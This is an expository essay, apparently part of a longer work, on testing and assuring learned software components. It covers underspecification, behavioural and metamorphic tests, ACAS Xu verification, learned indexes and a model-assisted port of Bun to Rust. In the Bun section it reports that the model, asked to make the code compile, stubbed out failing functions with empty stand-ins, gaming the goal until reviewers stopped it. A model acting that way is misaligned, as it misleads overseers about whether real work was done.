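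Karpathy himself warns that it is very hard to tell how a large trained network works, and that engineers will often have to choose between a model they understand that is 90% accurate and one they don't that is 99% accurate. He adds that networks can "silently fail", for example by absorbing biases from their training data. The possibility of silent failure undermines the accuracy comparison, because the 99% may come from an i.i.d. test. On such a test, the grass rule beat the body rule by 95% to 92%.

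Boykis replies in *Data ex machina* that a neural-network project has six steps, from collecting data to evaluating the result, and that the computer can take over only the network's design and training. She also asks what engineers would do if they could not understand why a network fails to tell a red traffic light from a green one. Her first objection is partly compatible with Karpathy's essay, since he expects people to curate the data and a few programmers to maintain the surrounding code. That code can be most of the system. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) estimate in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that a mature system may end up with at most 5% machine-learning code, while the rest connects it to everything else.

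Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, summarises a later talk in which Karpathy added Software 3.0, language models that people program by writing prompts in English. A prompt lets an engineer state the intended rule in words, but the model may not follow it. On CORE-100, instructions to list the conditions of a task hardly improved the models' choices.

### Hand-written and learned components compared

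The best reason to use a learned component is that some tasks have no adequate hand-written alternative. Sculley and colleagues say that machine learning is required in exactly those cases where software logic cannot express the desired behaviour without external data. Nobody can write a rule that identifies cows in all photographs, so a learned component with some shortcuts may still be the best option available.

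The missing rule also makes the component hard to check. A programmer can check a sorting program with a few lines of code that confirm the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. A complete check for a cow detector would need the rule that nobody can write. Engineers use labelled examples instead, and these may contain the same misleading cues as the training data. Karpathy's condition that evaluation should need few resources is not enough, because the evaluation must also measure what the designers want.

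| | Hand-written code | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | People can often state the required behaviour in advance | Examples stand in for much of that statement |
| Review | Colleagues can read the rule | Colleagues can inspect the data and training code, but can't read the rule in the weights |
| Testing | Reading the code can justify conclusions about untested inputs | There is usually little to support such conclusions |
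| Fault location | A failing test usually leads to particular lines | The cause may lie in the data, the weights or the prompt |
| Local repair | A programmer changes a few lines and reruns the tests | Retraining may change answers to unrelated inputs |
| Reuse | Documentation can state which inputs the code accepts | Performance depends on how closely new inputs resemble the training data |

The left-hand column describes hand-written code at its best. In practice, programmers often work from incomplete specifications, and large programs contain code that nobody has read for years. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. A programmer can also write a shortcut by hand, such as "mostly green means cow", though colleagues could at least see that rule and object to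 it.

### Retraining with a different random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether an i.i.d. score determines how a component behaves elsewhere. They first illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic that has only two unknown numbers, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a patient stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate

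$$r=\beta-\frac1D.$$

Case counts from the first weeks determine $r$ but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. If $r$ is 0.1 per day, $\beta$ could be 0.3 with $D=5$, or 0.15 with $D=20$. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the share of people infected at the same time peaks at about 6% with the first and about 30% with the second. More data from the same early weeks would not help much, but a medical study of how long patients stay infectious would.

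For deep networks, the researchers trained the same design on the same data many times, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million pictures, by training it further on ImageNet. They then ran stress tests on each copy, each designed to probe a particular kind of behaviour. Some used damaged versions of the ImageNet test pictures, and one used ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

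| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

A ResNet-50 whose accuracy on pixelated pictures was two standard deviations above the average would classify 24.5% of them correctly, and one equally far below the average would classify 14.9% correctly. An engineer could not tell the two models apart by their ordinary scores, because those scores showed no reliable correlation with scores on damaged pictures.

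The seed explains only part of the failure, however. The average ResNet-50 scored 50 points lower on ObjectNet than on ordinary ImageNet, while copies trained with different seeds differed from one another by a few tenths of a point, so nearly all of the loss was common to every copy. Retraining with new seeds can reveal failures that vary with the seed, but it can't reveal a shortcut that every copy learns.

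The differences between copies were larger in language tasks. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and then trained each version 20 times on each of two tasks. In the first task, rating how similar two sentences are, all 100 models' ratings had a correlation with human ratings of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the results with the share of women in each. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some copies relied on gender much more than others. In the second task, working out what a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate models did not rely noticeably more on gender, so a team could choose a copy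 that relied on it less without losing much accuracy.

The medical results are mixed. Ten networks for detecting eye disease differed only in their random seed, but their performance varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, but its small size doesn't fully explain the extra variation. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new camera. Ten networks for skin conditions also varied in accuracy within groups of patients with the same skin type. Chance could easily explain this variation for three of the four groups the researchers tested, and the evidence for the fourth was weak ($p=0.03$).

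An engineer should therefore treat a retrained network as a new component, even if the data, the code and the i.i.d. score are unchanged. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies to the trained model tested, not to its design as a whole. Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass others. In a further experiment on natural language inference, the copies' scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated.

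### Changing anything changes everything

Retraining is a common way to repair a learned component. Karpathy notes that when a network fails on rare cases, engineers add labelled examples of those cases instead of writing code. Training on the new examples may also change the network's answers to other inputs. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input changes, the model may give different weight to all the others. Changes to the training settings or the selection of data can have similar effects.

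A component can also fail because somebody corrected a fault elsewhere. Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees too high, and a model that predicts the true temperature from its readings has in effect learned to subtract two. If someone fixes the thermometer, the model's predictions become two degrees too low. Hand-written code that corrects for the thermometer would fail in the same way, but a programmer could find the line that subtracts two.

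Improving one model can make a whole system worse. Suppose three models vote on ten yes-or-no questions. Model A is wrong on questions 1, 2 and 3, model B on 4 and 5, and model C on 6 and 7. No two models are wrong on the same question, so the majority is right every time. An improved version of A is wrong only on questions 4 and 6. It makes one fewer error, but B is also wrong on 4 and C on 6, so the majority now gets both questions wrong.

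One of Sculley and colleagues' examples resembles a shortcut. A company introduces new product numbers but leaves the old ones in the data for a while, and its model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails. The researchers recommend regularly leaving out each input in turn to find those the model does not need, and keeping a fixed version of any input that another team may change. Their paper draws on experience at Google and does not measure how often such failures occur.

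### Behavioural test suites

Software engineers routinely test what a program does without looking at how it does it. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this approach to language models in a method called CheckList. The tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test consists of simple cases with known answers. "The food is not poor" should not count as negative.
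- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer alone, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction or not at all. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its sentiment more positive.

Templates let testers generate many test cases from one idea. For example, a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing produces "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of variations.

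Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment-analysis services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on film reviews. The table gives the percentage of test cases each system failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism ("not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
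| Opinion that changed over time | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Different place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Insult added | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

An ordinary test score can hide faults in a learned component. BERT was right on 91.5% of the benchmark's sentences with a negation, yet it failed most of the test cases that put the negation at the end. These failure rates do not measure how often customers encountered the errors, because the testers built the cases from templates they chose, which real messages may rarely follow.

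Microsoft's team had already tested its service extensively, including on negation, but then spent about five hours with the method and found many faults it had not known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people spent two hours each testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 faults they considered worth fixing. Those who received a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. Each group had only six people, but the results suggest most of the benefit came from the list.

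A list of tests can also be incomplete. The commercial services passed simple fairness tests, such as classifying "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues caution that this does not prove the services are fair.

### Metamorphic tests

Testers can run invariance and directional tests without knowing the right answer to each case. These tests are a form of metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998 for ordinary software. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of a program that squares numbers. A tester may not know the square of a long number, but the program must give the same result for $x$ and $-x$. Testers can use one such relation to check any number of automatically generated inputs without labels.

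*DeepTest* (2017) applied the method to networks that steer cars. Nobody can specify the correct steering angle for every picture of a road, but the angle should stay about the same if only the lighting changes. Checks like this found erroneous behaviour without a detailed specification.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest test on language models in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from earlier research and implemented 36 of them. One relation requires the answer to stay the same when the input is paraphrased. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models. On average, 18% of the tests failed, and the failure rate reached 80% for some relations.

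Many of these failures were false alarms, because a paraphrase can change the meaning and two differently worded answers can both be right. The researchers checked 937 failures by hand and found that about 62% were real. If those were typical, about 11 in every 100 tests exposed a real fault and 7 raised a false alarm. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task, and that the method caught faults that labelled tests had missed.

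Passing a test is weaker evidence about a component than failing one. A program that labels every message neutral passes every invariance test, because its output never changes. An image classifier that relies on grass in the background passes a test that changes only the lighting, because the grass is still there.

Engineers also cannot tell from a failed test what to repair in a learned component. Terragni points out that a failing test of ordinary code leads to a particular place in the code, whereas a language model's error may come from billions of weights trained on data that the engineer never saw. The engineer can change the prompt, filter the outputs or train the model further. Terragni recommends rerunning the same relations whenever the model, the prompt or the setting changes, and watching for a rise in the failure rate.

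### What 3,000 passes prove

Suppose a component passes 3,000 tests drawn independently from the situations it will meet. If it fails with probability $p$ each time, the chance of passing all $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

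For $n=3{,}000$, this gives 0.1%. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

Suppose some situation occurs once in 10,000 cases and the component always fails in it. The chance that none of the 3,000 tests includes it is $0.9999^{3000}$, or about 74%. Such a component would have a failure rate of 0.01%, well within the limit, but would still fail about 100 times in a million uses.

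| Tests, all passed | Failure rate, upper limit | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 situation is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

The limit holds only for the mixture of situations in the tests. If the rare situation is a cow on sand, and the component moves to a farm where one cow in five stands on sand, its failure rate rises from 0.01% to 20%. Engineers could not predict this from the 3,000 passes. The hospital studies showed how easily such a change happens when a network moves to a new site.

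The tests must also be independent. Suppose 20 templates produce 150 cases each, and all the cases from one template pass or fail together. The tester then has 20 independent results, and the upper limit is 14% instead of 0.1%. Consecutive frames from a video cause the same problem.

If a tester knows about a rare situation, testing it separately takes far fewer cases than random sampling. If the component passes 29 independent tests in that situation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails in at most about 10% of such cases. If the situation occurs about once in 10,000 cases, finding 29 examples by random sampling would take about 290,000 cases.

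The same arithmetic applies to hand-written code if the tester cannot see inside it. But a programmer who can read the code can often infer how it handles untested inputs. If a shop's program adds a delivery fee to orders under £50, reading the line that checks the order amount and testing a few amounts around £50 is enough to be confident about all the others. Engineers can seldom reason this way from the weights of a large network.

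### The evidence that safety standards require

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) calls for an assurance argument, which is a structured case, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe. The evidence covers the component's requirements, its data, the design of the surrounding system and the test results. The document also discusses the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments.

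Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example in which a network detects stop signs in video. The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They then take into account the vehicle's speed and braking, and how many frames the rest of the system needs before it acts. This leads to three requirements for the network:

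- When a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres, the network must detect it in 95% of frames.
- Where there is no sign, it must avoid reporting one in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These figures are illustrative, not measurements from a real car. They also show why a numerical target needs a supporting argument about how the errors are distributed. Suppose each sign appears in 40 frames, and the car stops if the network detects the sign in at least 20 of them. A network that misses each frame independently with a probability of 5% will practically never miss a sign. Another network might detect 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never detect the twentieth, perhaps because branches partly cover it. Both networks are right in 95% of frames, but a car using the second would drive past one sign in 20.

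Hawkins also requires a description of the inputs for which the safety claim holds. It covers both the roads and conditions in which the car may drive and technical properties such as image size and resolution. If an image is too dark or noisy, a separate step can reject it and trigger a safe response from the vehicle. Engineers must report known weaknesses, and the conditions that trigger them, to the people responsible for the whole vehicle, who can then add other protections.

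The dataset also needs its own evidence of safety. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) propose a framework, in line with ISO/PAS 8800, for collecting, labelling, selecting and maintaining data. It includes an analysis of the hazards that gaps in a dataset could cause. For example, a dataset with no images of cows on sand could lead a network to learn a shortcut.

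EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it published for comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The specifications cover systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

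In a discussion paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". This includes robustness tests, checks that the data is representative, monitoring during use, and configuration control, which tracks exactly which version is running. Configuration control matters more for a learned component than its i.i.d. score might suggest, because two networks that differ only in their random seed can behave differently on a new camera.

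Declaring a domain makes the safety claim narrower and easier to test, but someone still has to describe the domain. Hawkins expects engineers to add detail as they learn which features of the environment affect the network's output. The tests may contain too few signs behind branches to reveal that the network fails on them, until someone thinks of such signs or encounters one on the road.

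## Case reports: learned components in place of hand-written code

If engineers could list every input in advance, they would not have to think of unusual situations one by one. The designers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, came close by computing the best action for hundreds of millions of situations. The table compares ACAS Xu with database indexes that predict where a record is stored, cars driven by neural networks, a language model that gives advice inside a product, and a language model that writes ordinary code.

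| Case | Specification | Check on each output | Fallback | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | a table of best actions | compare with the table, if it fits on board | parts of the table | possibly a mid-air collision |
| Database index | return the record with this key | compare the keys | a wider search | a slower lookup |
| Driving | traffic law covers part of the task | only for some rules | the driver | injury or death |
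| Advice from a language model | a general aim in words | a person who knows the answer | ask the user | depends on the decision |
| Code written by a model | the old program and its tests | compiler, tests and reading | the previous version | a crash or wrong result |

### Compressing a collision-avoidance table

ACAS Xu uses seven inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. It advises either no action ("clear of conflict") or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The designers described how aircraft move and set a penalty for each outcome, and a program calculated the expected penalty of every action, so nobody wrote the decisions by hand. The results fill a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware.

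*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analysed a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until vertical separation is lost (nine values). *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reported that the networks performed as well as the table in simulated flights.

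Comparing individual table entries gives a less favourable result. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) measured how often each of five of the networks gave the same advice as the table.

| Network | Table advises "clear of conflict" | Table advises a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 68.5% |
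| 4 | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 59.9% |

Most entries advise no action, so an average over the whole table would hide the poor agreement on turns. But a network that disagrees with the table does not always cause a collision. It may advise a gentle left turn where the table advises a sharp one, and many entries describe situations that rarely occur in flight. The simulations and the comparison can therefore both be correct.

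The comparison may also exaggerate the disagreement. The table that Boniol and colleagues used has ten values for the time until vertical separation is lost, while the networks cover nine, so the networks may have learned from an earlier version of the table. Each network is meant for only one of those values, so testing it on entries for the others would unfairly lower its score.

### What Reluplex proved

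Reluplex, the program that gives Katz and colleagues' paper its name, can prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in a given range. It works because the networks are built from units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Consider a toy network whose input $x$ lies between 0 and 2 and whose output is

$$\max(0,\,x-1)+\max(0,\,1-x).$$

We can prove that the output never exceeds 1 by considering two cases. If $x$ is at least 1, the second unit gives zero and the output is $x-1$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is below 1, the first unit gives zero and the output is $1-x$, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs, which no finite set of tests could do.

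Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so splitting on all of them could produce $2^{300}$ cases. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the rule, splitting on a unit only when necessary. Katz and colleagues tested ten rules and often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was enough to settle the rest.

| Rule | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the cost score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
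| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, broken by 35 |
| Other aircraft straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all |
| Other aircraft straight ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all |
| Four rules for particular situations | 1 each | proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a sharp turn | 1 | no answer in time |
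| Large vertical separation after a gentle left turn: only "clear of conflict" or the same turn | 1 | broken |

The 35 networks that broke the second rule did not count as faulty, because they tend to repeat their previous advice and this was acceptable even when the other aircraft was far away. The rule was too strict, which shows that the usefulness of a proof depends on the rule it checks. Checking the last rule revealed a real disagreement between the network and the table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The earlier proofs would not apply to the retrained network.

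The proved rules also cover fewer situations than their short descriptions suggest. "Straight ahead and approaching" means a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, an angle of at most 3.4 degrees to either side, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second for the two aircraft. At those speeds, two aircraft at the same height would meet in less than a second, so a turn would come too late. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors but could not guarantee that they never affected a result.

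### Collisions that the rules do not cover

Checking a rule about one piece of advice cannot establish that a whole flight is safe, because the aircraft moves and the system gives new advice every second. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks together with the aircraft's movement. They assumed favourable conditions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice immediately, and a second aircraft that flies straight at constant speed.

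They first rounded the inputs to a grid, which left a finite number of cases. They then divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path that began with the aircraft outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet. They replayed each path they found with the original networks and without rounding.

They usually found a collision within a minute. In one case, the system advised a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get away. In another, its own aircraft was already moving out of the other's path, and the system turned it back. The proof of safety succeeded only with rounded inputs and the system's own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 964 feet per second, the original networks allowed a collision.

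Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft were at the same height, and 0.07 when they were closing vertically. In 150 million same-height encounters, the system's own aircraft was never in a collision while flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

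Bak and Tran did not run the same analysis on the original table, so their results do not show that compression caused the collisions. A slow aircraft may sometimes be unable to avoid a fast one whatever it does. Bak and Tran suspect a specific fault in one case, where the measured angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to 180 degrees and the advice switched from a gentle left turn to a sharp right one.

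Engineers can add a fallback by storing the parts of the table where a network is unreliable, but this uses some of the memory the network saved. Boniol and colleagues avoid approximation. They write each situation as 30 binary digits and represent the table as a diagram of yes-or-no questions about those digits, merging identical parts. The diagram gives the same advice as the table at every entry, but it stores only the best action, not the costs of the others. Changing the order of the questions reduced one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. They report that the method saves a lot of memory and runs on small onboard computers. A table's large size is not enough reason to use a learned component, because exact compression may also work.

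### Learned database indexes

Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, proposed using a model to look up database records, a task where its mistakes only slow the search. A database often keeps records sorted by a key, such as a customer number, and uses an index to find a given key. The usual index, a B-tree, narrows the search through a series of comparisons. A learned index predicts the record's position from the key, then searches nearby.

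1. The builder trains a model on the sorted keys and their positions.
2. The builder runs the model on every stored key and notes the largest error in each direction.
3. For a lookup, the model predicts a position, and the database searches the range that those errors allow.
4. The database compares the keys it finds with the one requested, and returns a record only if they match.

Suppose there are a million records, and the true position is never more than 120 places before the prediction or 80 places after it. If the model predicts position 500,000, the record must lie between 499,880 and 500,080. Searching those 201 positions by repeated halving takes at most 8 comparisons, while searching all million would take up to 20. A less accurate model would require searching a wider range, but the lookup would still return the right record.

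The guarantee depends on testing the model on every stored key, which is possible because the builder has the complete list, whereas no engineer has a complete set of photographs of cows. The guarantee no longer holds when the data changes. Inserting a record near the beginning moves all the later ones, so the index needs new error limits or some room for additions. The guarantee also may not hold when the database searches for the first record after a key that is not stored, because nobody measured the model's error for that key. The database can check whether the answer lies at the edge of the range and continue the search if it does.

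Kraska and colleagues also include a fallback for slow lookups. If part of the model makes errors above a set limit, a B-tree replaces that part.

Later benchmarks support learned indexes most clearly for data that does not change. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus et al., 2020), which Kraska co-wrote, found that they could outperform conventional indexes when the data stayed fixed and fitted in memory. *Are Updatable Learned Indexes Ready?* (Wongkham et al., 2022) tested versions that allow insertions and found that the advantage depended on the data and the workload. An engineer still has to measure whether the model is worth using, but a bad prediction will not make the index return the wrong record.

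### Driving networks

Nobody can list every road situation, and a wrong action by a car may be impossible to undo. According to Tesla's release notes, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving on city streets with a single neural network. Despite the software's name, the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary.

In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas. It cited 58 reports of traffic violations with the cars' driver-assistance system in use, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some reports described cars running red lights or entering lanes of oncoming traffic. Several red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Maryland, and NHTSA noted that Tesla had acted to correct the problem there.

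NHTSA's opening of an investigation does not mean it found the software defective, and it did not attribute the crashes to a shortcut. We also cannot tell from the reports whether the network drives worse than the code it replaced, because that would require comparable figures for both, including distance driven.

The rule against entering an intersection on a red light is easy to write by hand. But a program that enforces it needs the colour of the light as input, which usually comes from another network. If that network classifies a red light as green, the program will let the car through. The remaining fallback is the driver, who needs time to notice the mistake and brake. NHTSA planned to examine how much warning drivers had received.

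### The car-wash question inside a product

An engineer can also use a language model as a decision step by describing the decision in a prompt. Jo tested this with the car-wash question after InterviewMate, which coaches people during job interviews, answered it correctly while other assistants did not. The product's prompt included the STAR method, which makes the model write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of six sets of instructions.

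| Instructions | Right answers in 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

STAR clearly helped more than the facts about the user. Jo suggests that naming the task makes the model consider the car when it decides. In all 17 correct answers with STAR alone, the stated task was mainly about the car, and in the three wrong ones it was about the person. The last two rows add only two correct answers and one, respectively. These gains could easily be chance, so they only weakly support Jo's estimate of what each layer contributes.

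In the follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the ten-line prompt with STAR passed all 20 runs and then all 100 runs of a second test. These results did not carry over to the product, InterviewMate, whose prompt is more than 60 lines long. There, the same instructions gave the right answer in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

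The paper proposes that other instructions, such as "Lead with specifics", made the model answer before it had reasoned. In one reply from a separate manual test, the model did begin with "Short answer: Walk." and then worked out that the car had to be driven there. But in the 20 runs that all failed, the scoring program found no reply that mentioned the need for the car, so reasoning too late does not explain those failures. Of the six right answers with the other profile, only two mentioned this need. The other four may have been right for some other reason, or the scoring program may have missed the explanation.

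The long prompt also differed in instructing the model to play a candidate in a job interview and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. Testing prompts of intermediate length, or the long prompt with one instruction removed at a time, could separate these possible causes. The study covers only one question and one family of models.

While investigating, Jo found an ordinary programming error in the product. A line of code meant to compare two questions treated them as nearly identical whenever they had the same number of characters. "Should I walk or drive" therefore matched "tell me about yourself", and the product used a stored answer. A programmer could correct that error in one function, but the model's advice to walk could not be traced to any particular line of the prompt. Each added instruction had seemed reasonable when somebody wrote it.

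A product team could add a hand-written rule that a car wash needs a car, but it would need another rule for the couch and one for every other hidden constraint. The team could also have the model ask the user for clarification before deciding, though the model may not detect that clarification is needed.

### Code written by a model: the Bun port

A language model can also write a program and then play no part in running it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large example. Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, consisted mainly of about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig. Many of its bugs came from mistakes in managing memory, such as using memory after the program had released it. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

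Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. The account is therefore the developer's own. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices:

1. Sumner and the model wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Other copies of the model worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
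2. Up to 64 copies translated the 1,448 Zig files one by one, keeping the structure of the old code.
3. For each change, at least two further copies looked for errors. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that had written it.
4. The model worked through about 16,000 errors reported by the compiler.
5. It then corrected the program until the whole test suite passed on six platforms. On one of them, the suite contained 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million individual checks.

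The old program served as a detailed specification, and its tests could run unchanged on the new version because they were written in TypeScript. Few projects have both advantages. The reviewing copies also caught serious mistakes that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have made the program release the same memory twice.

A person still had to watch the process. When Sumner asked the model to make the code compile, it replaced some functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. This met the stated goal without doing the work, much as the pinball network scored points without using the flippers. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

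Passing every test did not make the port correct. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before, all of which the team has fixed. They include these:

- A line that looked the same in both languages behaved differently. In Zig it always ran, but Rust's compiler removed it from the release version. The line both checked a value and registered a file, so automatic page updates stopped working in some projects. The debugging version worked.
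- The model left a temporary value of 64 where the old code had used a much larger number. This lowered the number of long file names the program could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.
- A function that coloured text also changed the text it was meant to display, so a package called "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr".

In each case, engineers could trace the fault to particular lines and change them without retraining anything. A comment marked the temporary value as a stand-in, so a careful reader could have found it before any user did. But the change added about a million lines, which would take someone reading 500 lines an hour, eight hours a day, about 250 working days to read. Sumner read much of the code himself and otherwise checked that the reviewing copies were catching errors. Those copies were the same model that wrote the code, so they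 may have overlooked the same things.

The compiler's guarantees also don't fully cover the roughly 4% of the Rust code marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks, often because the code calls a library in another language. Tests inherited from the old program can miss errors that program already had. The port copied one such error, an off-by-one index, and the lower limit on file names let users trigger it.

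After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review and began feeding automatically generated inputs to the parts of Bun that read files. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 corrections, which people reviewed. Sumner reports that the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, has used the port since June 2026, and Willison (2026) confirmed that his copy contained the new version of Bun, then available only as a preview.

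This approach works only if code can express the rule, so it would not help with recognising cows. A model could write a complete program for the car-wash question, but only after somebody had decided which constraints the program should check.
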